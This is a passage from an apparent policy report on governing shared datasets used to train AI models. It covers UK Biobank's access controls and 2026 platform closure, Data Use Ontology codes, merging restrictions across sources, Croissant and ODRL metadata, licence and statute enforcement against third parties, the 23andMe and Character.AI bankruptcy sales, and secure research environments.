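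The deletion clause covers the data that UK Biobank supplied but lets users keep their results, provided they comply with the rest of the agreement. Under the AI guidance, those results include a trained model's weights. A pool that copied the clause would have no end date for the model unless it set one separately.

The threat of refusing future access would also be weaker, because a developer that has trained its model may not need the pool again for years, if ever. Heart researchers, by contrast, come back for new scans and updated hospital records.

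### Approving a purpose nobody knows yet

Approval for a specific purpose is the hardest term to transfer. Suppose a developer asks the heart pool for records to train a general-purpose assistant, which will answer questions about medicine, tax and cooking. The developer can describe the data, method and computers used in training, but it can't describe the assistant's uses because customers will choose them after release. By UK Biobank's standard, this is very close to a request to study anything about everything, and much of the eventual use would have nothing to do with health.

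Checks after approval wouldn't help much either. UK Biobank looks for misuse by comparing publications with the approved application, so it would miss an insurer that sets premiums with a downloaded model and publishes nothing about it.

The steward could insist on a narrower model, approved only for heart disease, and make the developer apply again before adding a use. UK Biobank already considers requests to widen a project's scope, provided the new work is consistent with the original. Narrow approval would respect what the patients agreed to and suit a company selling one diagnostic tool to hospitals, but it would not work for an assistant with millions of users.

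Or the steward could list forbidden uses, such as pricing insurance or monitoring employees, and require the developer to forbid them in its own terms. A developer could sign that honestly without predicting every use. But the steward would have to think of the harmful uses in advance, and anyone who downloaded the weights could ignore the list.

A more promising approach is to approve how the developer offers the model. NIH has a precedent in imputation servers. Cheap genetic tests read only part of a person's DNA, and an imputation server fills in the gaps by comparing the result to a reference panel built from other people's more complete records, some of which are under controlled access. Researchers upload their own data and get the completed version back without receiving the controlled records, and the server deletes the data after seven days. NIH currently permits this only in limited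 cases and doesn't let approved users build their own servers. In its draft, NIH asks whether it should, if a federal agency funds or runs the server and the operator protects it against attacks designed to extract the underlying data.

With an imputation server, the data steward approves a known operator and a known service, and doesn't have to approve each user's project. A developer that offered its model only online could accept similar terms, and could log requests and refuse some of them. But a general assistant does thousands of jobs rather than one, so the developer would have to judge purposes that the steward never saw.

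Purpose approval therefore looks workable for specialised models. For general models, the steward would be approving a developer and a method of release. It could still accept that for some data, but it shouldn't tell contributors that their records will serve only a stated purpose. A patient's consent to heart research does not cover "AI development", however carefully the committee reviewed the company.

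### Is vetting worth the wait?

The figures for delay are mostly estimates by stewards and by organisations that advise applicants. Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Quick Guide* (2020), written for drug researchers, estimated that a successful UK Biobank application took about 19 weeks. In 2022 UK Biobank promised a decision in "a matter of weeks" and aimed to review registrations within five days. But in March 2026 Steno Diabetes Center Aarhus' *Requesting access to the UK Biobank through SDCA’s project* (2026) warned the centre's Danish researchers that registration alone might take a few weeks.

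Other biobanks have similar waits. China Kadoorie Biobank's *How long will it take to receive the data?* gives a maximum of about 16 weeks from registration to release. Signing the agreement and paying take six to eight of those weeks, according to its *Data access procedures*, so up to half the wait may go on paperwork that adds no scrutiny. Our Future Health, a British health research programme, promises in *Apply to access the data* to answer registrations within two weeks. A board that includes members of the public then reviews the study.

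A four-month wait is tolerable for a three-year study, but it could shut down a small AI team with six months of funding. Vetting also favours established researchers. Newcomers have difficulty supplying a list of peer-reviewed papers, and independent researchers have no institution to sign the agreement. NIH bars institutions in countries of concern regardless of the individual scientist's record. UK Biobank charges students and applicants from poorer countries less, but under its 2022 procedures the lower fee covered access only through the cloud platform, while other applicants could pay to download the data.

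Weak checks also harm honest users when the steward finally tightens them. UK Biobank shut its platform to everyone on 23 April 2026 and stopped analyses that were still running. Researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines, and in mid-September some were still asking when the platform would reopen. UK Biobank also stopped taking new applications and said it aimed to resume them in late 2026. By December a staged reopening was under way, and the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* invited researchers to a briefing about it on the 16th.

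The usual argument for accepting these burdens is that vetting deters casual misuse. This is plausible because few people will wait weeks and involve their employer's lawyers just to satisfy their curiosity. But these stewards don't publish any measure of this effect, and anyone who borrows a login skips the vetting.

There is better evidence that vetting users helps a steward respond after something has gone wrong. UK Biobank traced all three listings to approved projects, banned the institutions involved and emailed 28,582 researchers within hours of closing the platform. The steward of a freely downloadable dataset has no list of users to trace, contact or ban. Being able to respond this way justifies a wait of some weeks for hospital records, but it matters much less for open recordings like those in Common Voice.

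## Merging datasets that carry different restrictions

The access committee of a merged pool may have to check requests against thousands of sets of conditions. *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard* (Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues, 2023) counts about 3,600 groups of records with their own conditions in dbGaP, NIH's genetic archive. Some conditions were written in standard phrases and others in the contributing institution's own words.

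Committees also read the same words differently. When a consent form rules out "commercial use", some committees refuse all companies, while others refuse only commercial projects, whoever runs them. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021), in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*, add that a committee's reading can shift over time, so the data may be used in ways that participants never agreed to.

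### Turning a consent form into a code

In 2019, the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genetic data, approved the Data Use Ontology (DUO), a common vocabulary for data use conditions. DUO gives each standard condition a number with a permanent meaning. Permission terms set the broad purpose, and modifiers add limits or duties.

| Term | Type | Effect |
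|---|---|---|
| General research use (DUO_0000042) | Permission | Any research |
| Health or medical or biomedical use (DUO_0000006) | Permission | Health research only |
| Disease-specific research (DUO_0000007) | Permission | Research on one disease, which a second code names |
| Non-commercial use only (DUO_0000018) | Modifier | No commercial use |
| Collaboration required | Modifier | Users must work with the original researchers |
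| No general methods use | Modifier | No using the data to develop software or algorithms |

In the heart pool, the 58-year-old patient's form would be coded as DUO_0000007 plus the number for heart disease in Mondo, a standard catalogue of diseases. An applicant describes the project with the same kind of codes, and software compares the two sets of codes. The codes form a hierarchy in which disease research is a kind of health research, which is a kind of general research. A project on heart failure can therefore use records open to heart research, health research or any research, but a project on health in general can't use the heart-only records.

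Some restrictions don't fit the vocabulary. In the 2023 study, Lawson and colleagues translated dbGaP's restrictions by hand and fully matched 93%. About 3% matched only in part. For example, one restriction allowed research on "brain health and disease", but Mondo has no code for brain health, only for brain disease. Another 3% had no match, often because they named a subject such as ageing or smoking instead of a disease. Replacing these restrictions with the nearest code would change what participants agreed to, so Lawson and colleagues recommend writing the codes into consent forms before anyone signs.

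The usual figure for DUO's adoption, more than 200,000 datasets by 2021, is misleading because 203,900 of them come from a single Japanese biobank network that counts every sample as a dataset. The other organisations in the count had coded about 2,500 between them.

### Software against committees

The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built DUOS, software that compares a request's codes with a dataset's and recommends a decision. In the main test, Cabili, Lawson and colleagues could code 118 of 123 restrictions and all 52 research proposals, and the software agreed with the human committee every time (*Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, 2021). Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues report that 51 requests were compared (*Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, 2022).

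This is encouraging, but 51 requests is a small sample. Even with no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The datasets all came from the Broad Institute, whose staff helped to develop the software. The test also assumed that each proposal was truthful, so it didn't measure whether software would catch an applicant who lied about the purpose.

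In *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*, the committee members interviewed unanimously rejected full automation, and many doubted that software could judge the ethical and cultural context of sensitive data. One said their committee includes community members partly to raise concerns that scientists might miss. When Rahimzadeh and colleagues wrote, DUOS only advised committees. Its developers planned to automate approvals gradually, starting with data open to any research, where a mistake about purpose is least likely.

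### Carrying approvals between repositories

DUO codes describe the data, but a repository also needs to know what a user has permission to see. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers can carry that information between repositories in a Passport, a bundle of digital statements called visas. One type of visa lists the controlled datasets that the researcher may open. Others record the researcher's employer and role, their status as a genuine researcher, the terms they have accepted, and their accounts elsewhere.

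Suppose a hospital's committee approves a researcher to use its heart records. The hospital issues a visa and signs it digitally so that any change can be detected. A service called a broker passes the visa to the system guarding the files, which checks the signature and grants or refuses access. *Implementation of Privacy and Security for a Genomic Information System* explains that the standard fully defines the exchange between the broker and that system but leaves some earlier steps to each organisation.

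In 2021, Passports and DUO codes were still separate, but GA4GH planned to put approved purposes into visas. A researcher cleared for cancer research could then automatically open every dataset that permits it, including ones added later. This would save months of repeated applications but also make a borrowed login, like those in the UK Biobank case, much more valuable.

### What a merged pool permits

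Once every source has codes, a steward can work out the conditions on the merged pool. Let P(i) be the set of uses that source i permits and O(i) the set of duties it imposes. Then

P(pool) = P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ … ∩ P(n)

O(pool) = O(1) ∪ O(2) ∪ … ∪ O(n)

The symbol ∩ denotes only what all the sets share, and ∪ denotes everything that appears in any of them. The pool permits a use only if every source permits it, and its users must fulfill every duty that any source imposes. Adding a source can therefore never widen the permissions or remove a duty.

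In a hypothetical example, a steward holds three datasets. Dataset A has 600,000 records, allows any research and requires users to credit the source. Dataset B has 300,000 records, allows only non-profit health research and requires ethics approval. Dataset C has 100,000 records, allows only cancer research and requires deletion after three years. If the steward merges them without marking which dataset each record came from, the merged file can be used only for non-profit cancer research, and all three duties apply to every record. Dataset C supplies a tenth of the records, but its terms prevent the other 900,000 from being used for anything except cancer research.

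The steward can avoid most of this loss by keeping each record's source and conditions attached to it and selecting only the records each project is permitted to use.

| Project | Records available from one merged file | Records available if they stay separable |
|---|---|---|
| University study of breast cancer | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| University study of diabetes | None | 900,000 (A and B) |
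| Company's cancer test | None | 700,000 (A and C) |
| Company's general-purpose model | None | 600,000 (A alone) |

The last row assumes that training a commercial model counts as research. If A's contributors meant "any research" more narrowly, the company gets nothing.

dbGaP already works this way. It divides a study's participants into "consent groups" according to what they agreed to, and researchers apply for each group separately. The 2,425 studies that Lawson and colleagues examined had about one and a half groups each on average.

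### What separation costs

Each record has to keep its label through every cleaning, sorting and conversion step. The heart pool lost its labels when an engineer used a format with no column for them. Some steps mix the sources even when the labels are kept. If the steward joins a patient's entries from A and B, the joined record takes on both sets of conditions. If an engineer fills in missing blood pressures in A with the average from all three datasets, the filled-in records partly depend on B and C.

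Software can in principle track the restrictions on merged datasets. *Me want cookie! Towards automated and transparent data governance on the Web* (2024) describes a policy language by Zhao and Zhao that derives the conditions on a program's output from the conditions on its inputs. Official rules are less developed. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked NIH, in comments on its draft access policy, to explicitly address linked and derived datasets.

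Separation also leaves developers with less data for each model and increases the computing they need. The company with the general-purpose model loses 40% of the records, possibly including most of those from cancer patients, so its model may work worse for these patients. A developer with several purposes would have to train several models, because standard training mixes the influence of all the records it uses.

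Some sources are hard to combine even when the steward labels them carefully. If one source allows only heart research and another only cancer research, a study that uses both must qualify as both, as a study of heart damage from chemotherapy might. Other sources come with conflicting duties. Germany's Health Data Use Act requires researchers who use health data under it to publish their results, so they couldn't combine that data with a company's trial records if the company insisted on keeping all findings secret. Two share-alike licences also conflict if each requires the merged dataset to carry only that licence. When duties conflict, the only solution is to leave one source out, unless a contributor agrees to change its terms.

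### Croissant and ODRL

Machine-learning datasets have equivalents of these codes. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists a dataset's contents, structure and licence in an accompanying file that programs can read. MLCommons (2026) reported that 700,000 datasets had such files. Dataset sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate them, and TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main tools for building models, can use them to load data.

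Since version 1.1, published in January 2026, a Croissant file can also state what users may do with the data. MLCommons recommends DUO codes for simple conditions and the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) for complicated ones. ODRL, a web standard, expresses permissions, prohibitions and duties. For example, an ODRL permission can let a named institute use a set of X-rays only for medical research and only with the patients' consent.

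According to *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026), the International Data Spaces Association requires ODRL for usage policies in its protocol for exchanging data between organisations, and the European data infrastructure project Gaia-X has also adopted ODRL.

Permissions have proved easier to encode than duties. *Extending the W3C Data Privacy Vocabulary* (2026) expressed permissions under the German health data law in ODRL but did not yet have terms for the duties to register projects and publish results. A steward could therefore compute a merged pool's permitted uses automatically but still have to list some of its duties by hand.

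It is also easy to write a code that doesn't match the prose. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) includes an example that is supposed to allow non-commercial general research but uses the code for health research. If the standard's own editors can make this mistake, contributors new to the codes probably will too.

Language models could do some of the translation. In *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies*, Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues (2025) used models such as GPT-4 to turn written instructions into ODRL, with up to 92% accuracy on 12 test cases. Newer models would probably do better. But if the translation omitted a single "non-profit" condition, the dataset would be open to every company, so somebody should still check the result against the original form.

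### Whether anything acts on the codes

*A Policy Profile for Croissant* (Chernov, 2026) points out that Croissant 1.1 provides a place to write conditions but no procedure for deciding whether a request meets them. Two programs can both follow the standard and reach opposite decisions. The standard also doesn't specify whether a program that encounters an unfamiliar condition should refuse the request or ignore the condition. ODRL leaves the same decisions to whoever writes the software. MLCommons therefore overstates what Croissant 1.1 does when it describes the standard as an "active enforcer" of data governance.

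Chernov's proposed extension supplies the missing procedure. It permits only five kinds of comparison, such as "at least this number" or "one of this list", rejects anything it can't evaluate, and records what it checked. Its decisions matched those of the existing checker that controlled access to three datasets in a public genomics test pipeline. Each check took about a ten-thousandth of a second, so speed is no reason to skip it. But the extension doesn't handle duties or verify who is requesting access, and results from three datasets in a test pipeline may not hold for training a large model.

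The tests also showed that a policy can pass validation and still be too permissive. One policy, meant to admit only data labelled "illumina", after a brand of sequencing machine, also admitted "illu" because its author had left out a pair of brackets. Chernov fixed the error, but a steward would have had no warning of it.

Publication requirements were the main pressure to write Croissant files in 2025 and 2026. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires them for new datasets, and *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that from 2026 they must include "responsible AI" information. This information covers topics such as known biases and intended uses, but software can't use it to approve or refuse a request.

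The data with the strictest conditions is the least likely to have a file describing it. Hugging Face and Kaggle generate one only after somebody uploads the data, and most controlled-access agreements forbid uploading it. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that stewards can run on their own machines. The tool described a hospital database of 886 million rows in about half a minute. It works out the columns and data types from the files, but a person still has to supply the conditions of use.

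Even a correct and complete code only restricts software written to follow it. Chernov designed the extension so that a file still loads normally after someone deletes every policy term, which makes it easier for existing tools to adopt. A steward can make the check compulsory by running it on its own server before releasing any records. Once the records are released, an engineer at the company can delete the conditions and train on all million records, and the software will still run normally.

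## Whether restrictions bind people who never signed

The engineer who deletes the conditions from a file breaks the company's data agreement with the steward. If the engineer then gives the file to a friend at another firm, that firm breaks no agreement, because it never made one with the steward. Under the rule of privity of contract, an agreement creates duties only for the parties to it. Since 1999 English law has let outsiders enforce benefits that a contract gives them, unless the contract rules this out, as UK Biobank's does, but a contract still can't impose duties on them.

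ProCD sold telephone listings on CD-ROM, under a licence that barred commercial use of the consumer edition. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeal court ruled for ProCD because Zeidenberg had accepted the licence by using the disc. The court added that the licence would not have affected someone who found a disc in the street.

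### Suing the stranger

Suppose a contractor at the medical software company copies the heart pool's records and sells them to a fitness start-up. The steward can sue the company for breach of contract, but English courts normally award damages for the claimant's own financial loss, and the steward, a charity that charges only its costs, has lost very little. A judge can also order the company to delete its copies, but the start-up would still have its copy.

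To sue the start-up, the steward needs a right that holds against everyone. Copyright is such a right, but it protects original expression, not facts such as a patient's blood pressure. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the work of compiling a phone book does not create copyright in its listings. A compiler can hold copyright in an original selection or arrangement, but the start-up can avoid infringing it by copying the numbers into its own format. UK Biobank has used copyright notices to get GitHub to remove files, but GitHub's compliance doesn't show that a court would uphold the claim.

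The UK and the EU also have a database right, which suits the heart pool better. It lasts 15 years and protects anyone who invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data. Anyone who extracts a substantial part without permission infringes it, even if they never signed an agreement. But in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data doesn't count. The hospitals' spending on ECGs therefore wouldn't qualify, though the charity's spending on gathering and checking the records might. The right also applies only within the territory that grants it. The US has no equivalent, and British pools created since 2021 aren't covered by the EU right.

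The laws on trade secrets and breach of confidence can bind someone who never signed an agreement but knew, or should have known, that information was confidential. A firm that innocently bought the records from a broker can become liable if it keeps using them after the steward writes to say they are confidential, so a steward should mark its files and send that letter quickly. But a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret, which is harder to show for data that thousands of projects hold. Removing names protects patients but also weakens their own claim against anyone who misuses the records. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal held that pharmacists did not breach patients' confidence by passing anonymised prescription data to a company.

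### Licences that follow the data

Programmers solved part of this problem decades ago by attaching conditions to copyright. Anyone who copies a program needs the owner's permission, which the owner gives only to people who follow the licence. Someone who ignores the licence therefore infringes copyright, even if they never signed anything. In 2024 a Paris appeal court ordered Orange, the French telecoms company, to pay more than €500,000 for using open-source code from a small firm, Entr'Ouvert, without following its licence.

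Share-alike licences, such as the Open Database License for the volunteer-made world map OpenStreetMap, apply the same idea to data. Each recipient gets a licence directly from the original owner, so the owner can sue the fifth recipient without tracing contracts through the other four. But this works only if the owner has a right to license. For a database of facts in the US, the licence may be only a contract, and strangers can again reply that they never agreed to it.

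It is unclear whether a model trained on share-alike works must carry the same licence. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019), which proposed a licence for machine-learning data, called this highly uncertain. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) concludes that a model is most likely a derivative work, so a developer who publishes one trained on share-alike works must use their licence. On that reading, a developer who keeps the model in-house and sells access to it has no such duty.

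The Open Database License applies its share-alike requirement to adapted databases but not to "produced works" such as printed maps. Model weights seem closer to a printed map, since nobody can look up separate entries in them.

Two European courts reached different conclusions in November 2025 about whether models contain copies of their training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which the models could reproduce. Neither case was about a share-alike licence. The programmers' lawsuit against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, over a coding assistant trained on open-source code, is closer to that issue. In 2024 the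 judge dismissed most of the claims but let the claim for breach of open-source licences continue.

Even a clear win for the photographers and songwriters would do little to help the heart pool, because their works are creative. The heart model was trained on measurements, in which the steward probably has no copyright.

### Licences that forbid uses

Responsible AI Licenses, known as RAIL, restrict what people do with a model. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues proposed such licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) to make those restrictions legally enforceable. BigScience released BLOOM under an early RAIL licence, which lists forbidden uses and obliges anyone who passes on the model to impose the same list on the next recipient. The licence also covers any model trained to imitate BLOOM, even one trained only on text that BLOOM generated. According to *New Tools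 are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), Llama, Gemma, Stable Diffusion and many DeepSeek models have also come with clauses restricting how people use them.

Such a licence could have bound the life insurer. If the software company had forbidden insurance pricing and made people accept the terms before downloading, the insurer would have become a party to a contract. The company would then have had a claim against the insurer, but the steward would have had one only if the licence gave it one.

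The licence is much weaker against an insurer that gets the model from another site without seeing the terms, because the company would have to rely on copyright in the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent but argues that weights are unlikely to qualify, because copyright requires a human author. Even if they did, setting a premium isn't copying, and a US appeal court held in 2010 that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns something copyright controls, such as copying.

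Terms also disappear as people adapt models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes severe legal uncertainty when someone builds on a model with AI-specific restrictions and releases the result under an ordinary licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) analysed the licences of more than 170,000 model repositories and found that responsible AI licences are increasingly common but follow no single standard. No court appears to have enforced one of these clauses against someone further down the chain who never agreed to it.

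### Laws that bind whoever holds the data

A statute can bind people who never agreed to anything. In the UK and the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any organisation that decides how to use personal data, however it got the data. The fitness start-up would need a legal ground for using the heart records and a second one because they concern health, and it would probably have neither.

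Section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it, or to keep the data without that consent after obtaining it. The contractor who sold the file and a start-up that knew where it came from could both be guilty. Section 171 covers people who re-identify patients in de-identified records.

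All of this depends on the data being personal. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded records can be personal data for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. So a third party with a coded copy may have fewer duties than the hospital that supplied it.

The same limit applies to models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together EU regulators, took the view in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. If the software company prevents memorisation well enough, the GDPR no longer covers the model's weights. The insurer must still follow the GDPR when it runs its own customers' details through the model, but the 58-year-old patient's wish to support only heart research does not affect that.

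Data protection law is also hard to enforce against companies abroad. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the UK or EU or monitor their behaviour. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web. Several European regulators fined it, and in October 2025 a UK tribunal accepted that British data protection law could apply to it. But Clearview has no office in Europe, and regulators have struggled to collect the fines.

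The European Health Data Space Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2025, comes closest to a statute for shared pools. Hospitals and other holders must make health records available for purposes such as research. A university or company applies to a national body for a permit that names its purpose, which can be training an AI system. The applicant then works in a secure environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. The Regulation forbids using the records to raise insurance premiums, decide on job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as weapons. The national body can revoke a permit and bar an offender from access for up to five years.

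These bans would remove the need for each steward to negotiate its own list of forbidden uses. But the Regulation's fines apply to data holders and permit holders, so anyone else who got a leaked copy would mainly face penalties under the GDPR. A permit holder can also train a model that contains no personal data and publish it. The bans cover data obtained through a permit, and a court would have to decide whether they extend to an insurer that downloads the model.

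The US Department of Justice's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts where data goes more than what it is used for. It bars people and companies in the US from selling or licensing large sets of sensitive data to China, Russia and other "countries of concern", or to buyers with close ties to them. The threshold is more than 10,000 people for health records and more than 100 for genomes. The rule also covers de-identified and encrypted data.

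The rule also extends its reach through contracts. An American who sells such data to a buyer in any other foreign country must make the buyer promise not to resell it to a country of concern, and must report known or suspected violations. This resembles the flow-down in BigScience's design, except that a government can punish a seller who leaves the promise out. In one of the rule's worked examples, a company may not license a chatbot to a prohibited buyer if it knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce the bulk records in its training data. But the rule doesn't stop an American insurer from using the same records to set premiums, and it exempts some federally funded research.

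| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Now | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Section 170 | Now | A fine, but no prison sentence |
| European Health Data Space | Most rules on research use from March 2029, and for genetic and some other data from March 2031 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US bulk data rule | Since April 2025, with audit and compliance duties since October 2025 | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations |

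### When the steward is sold

A steward can also go bankrupt, and its data could then be sold to pay its creditors. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, and Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, followed in October 2026. Neither ran a training pool with outside contributors. But more than 80% of 23andMe's 13 million customers had joined its research programme, and TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* points out that long emotional conversations are useful for training chatbots.

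More than 30 states objected when 23andMe proposed to sell its business to TTAM, a non-profit that co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy it. 23andMe replied that bankruptcy law overrode state limits on transferring personal data, as long as its privacy policy allowed a sale. In *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri rejected that argument. If a law forbids a company to sell something, whether firearms, human organs or customer records, bankruptcy doesn't generally allow the sale.

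The court approved the $305 million sale of 23andMe to TTAM without requiring express consent from every customer, as its privacy adviser, the law professor Neil Richards, had recommended. Customers instead got notice and a chance to delete their data, and about 1.9 million had deleted their accounts by the time of the hearing. 23andMe's privacy statement had warned since 2007 that customers' information might be sold with the business. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, always let customers delete their data, share no personal data with insurers and accept limits on reselling the business.

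23andMe planned to move the data into a new subsidiary and then sell that subsidiary to TTAM. California appealed, but a federal district judge agreed with the company that the state's genetic privacy law does not apply to sales of ownership, according to iTiger's *US judge won't block 23andMe bankruptcy sale to co-founder*. A restriction on transferring data may therefore not apply when someone buys the company that holds it.

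Bankruptcy also reduced what regulators could collect for past failures. In July 2026, the bankruptcy judge barred California from seeking money from the former 23andMe over a breach that exposed the data of about 6.9 million customers (Stempel, *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*, 2026). The state could still seek other remedies. In October, it announced a $6 million settlement, subject to the court's approval (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026).

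Character.AI's users had less to rely on. The company stated in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The government office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous", and Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the company's own chatbot told users their conversations were confidential. In this case too, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy adviser.

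In November the company signed a sale contract with Smirks and Pangs, a firm only days old. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the seller's privacy promises expired when the sale closed and that the buyer made none for the period afterwards. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent.

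Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale that included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The states argued that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore the old privacy policy, refuse deletion requests and resell the chats. They wanted the court to reject the deal, or at least to exclude children's chats and add protections for everyone else, according to the Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan*.

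They had won part of this by 2 December, when *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs as the winner with a bid of over $32 million. Adults' chats would move with the platform, but under-18s' accounts and data would not. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, which protects users much less than the written conditions TTAM accepted. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

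In both cases, state officials pressed for stronger protection than the customers' agreements gave them. These agreements are also easy for a company to change. The 23andMe court looked only at the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing, so a company could weaken its policy shortly before filing. Courts can still appoint a privacy adviser if they notice such a change.

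The heart charity would start from a stronger position under American law, which lets a bankrupt non-profit sell property only if the sale follows the other laws on such transfers. The hospitals could improve on this by licensing their records to the charity instead of giving them away, and by forbidding any transfer without their consent. The 23andMe opinion cites earlier cases in which restrictions like this bound a bankruptcy trustee.

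The restriction should apply at all times, not just in bankruptcy, because American law lets a trustee ignore terms that take property away when its owner becomes insolvent. It should also treat a change of owner at the charity or any of its users as a transfer. Otherwise the life insurer could buy the medical software company and gain control of the heart records without anyone moving a file.

### Which duties need a statute

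A contract works best for duties that an approved user carries out while still needing something from the steward, and worst for duties that must continue after the user no longer controls the data or the model.

| Duty | What a contract can carry | Where a statute is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on purpose | The approved user's own projects | Uses by strangers, and by people who download a model |
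| Limit on onward sharing | A claim against the user who leaked | A penalty for whoever knowingly receives or keeps the copy |
| Security | Nearly all of it | Holders who have no agreement |
| Record-keeping | Nearly all of it | Access to a stranger's logs |
| Deletion | The approved user's copies | Copies in other hands, and data sold in a bankruptcy |
| Incident reporting | The approved user's own leaks | Leaks at firms that have no agreement |
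| Safety of the resulting model | Tests before release, and the choice not to release | What strangers do with a model after its release |

A statute can work alongside a contract. The European Health Data Space sets specific terms for each permit holder and backs them with fines, which a charity cannot impose. A steward outside such a scheme can still use its agreement to require safety tests before a model is released, when the steward has the most leverage over the developer.

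Privacy law doesn't cover data that isn't about people. If someone leaks measurements showing which mutations make a virus more infectious, the GDPR doesn't apply, copyright probably doesn't cover the measurements, and the recipient has signed no agreement. American law makes it a crime to possess certain dangerous pathogens without registration, however the holder got them. A legislature could write a similar rule for the most dangerous datasets.

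## Keeping the data in place and letting only results out

The main advantage of confining records to a secure research environment is that strangers never get a copy of the data, so the steward doesn't need to sue them. Genomics England's *privacy notice* describes its environment for studying patients' genomes as "a reading library not a lending library". The UK government's *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) confirmed plans to make such environments the default way for researchers to use NHS data in England.

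### From login to release

Suppose an analyst at the medical software company wants to know whether patients in the heart pool who take a certain drug have fewer heart attacks.

1. The analyst logs in with a personal account and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.
2. The system opens a workspace, which holds only the records approved for this project and can't send files to the open internet.
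3. The analyst uploads code and runs it on the records. The steward screens uploads, because they could contain malicious software or outside data that would help to identify patients.
4. The analyst asks to take out a file of results, and the steward runs an output check, also called an airlock, to see whether the file reveals anything about an individual.
5. If the file passes, the analyst downloads it.

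Output checks have to catch small counts as well as names. Suppose a results table shows that the smallest hospital treated 40 patients for heart failure, of whom 37 were over 60 and 3 were younger. A neighbour of one of the three might guess who that patient is. Deleting the 3 doesn't help if the table still shows the 40 and the 37, because readers can subtract one from the other. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to leave very small counts out of their published totals as well, or to round the numbers.

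A block on downloading original files is a separate control, and much easier to get around. The steward marks each file it supplies, and the system blocks marked files from being exported. But an analyst can open a marked file, delete a column and save the rest under a new name, and the system will treat the new file as the analyst's own work. Only a check of the contents would reveal that it still has one row per patient. In April 2026 UK Biobank blocked exports of its original files but did not check the contents of other files, and people at Chinese hospitals had exported altered tables of participants' records.

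### How UK Biobank moved to a platform

UK Biobank began letting researchers download its data in 2012. It first built a cloud platform because sequencing the genomes of 500,000 people would produce petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), too much to send to every research team. Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, gave £20 million for the platform, which opened to all researchers in September 2021. The genome sequences stayed on the platform, but researchers could still download most other data.

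In May 2024 UK Biobank decided that new projects would work only on its platform, with a few exceptions. By the end of August it had also blocked downloads of the original files from thousands of existing workspaces. About 3,000 projects kept the copies they already had.

UK Biobank began specifying an automated output check in March 2025 and started looking for a supplier in February 2026. In 2025 it also agreed with NHS England and the government that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until the check was in place, but other health records remained available without one. In March 2026 medConfidential remarked on the apparent lack of output checking. For about 20 months, UK Biobank relied on a written rule, a training course and alerts that arrived only after an unusual download had happened.

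UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and told researchers to expect it back in early May. Collins later announced a phased reopening from September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each project and institution had to meet its own obligations.

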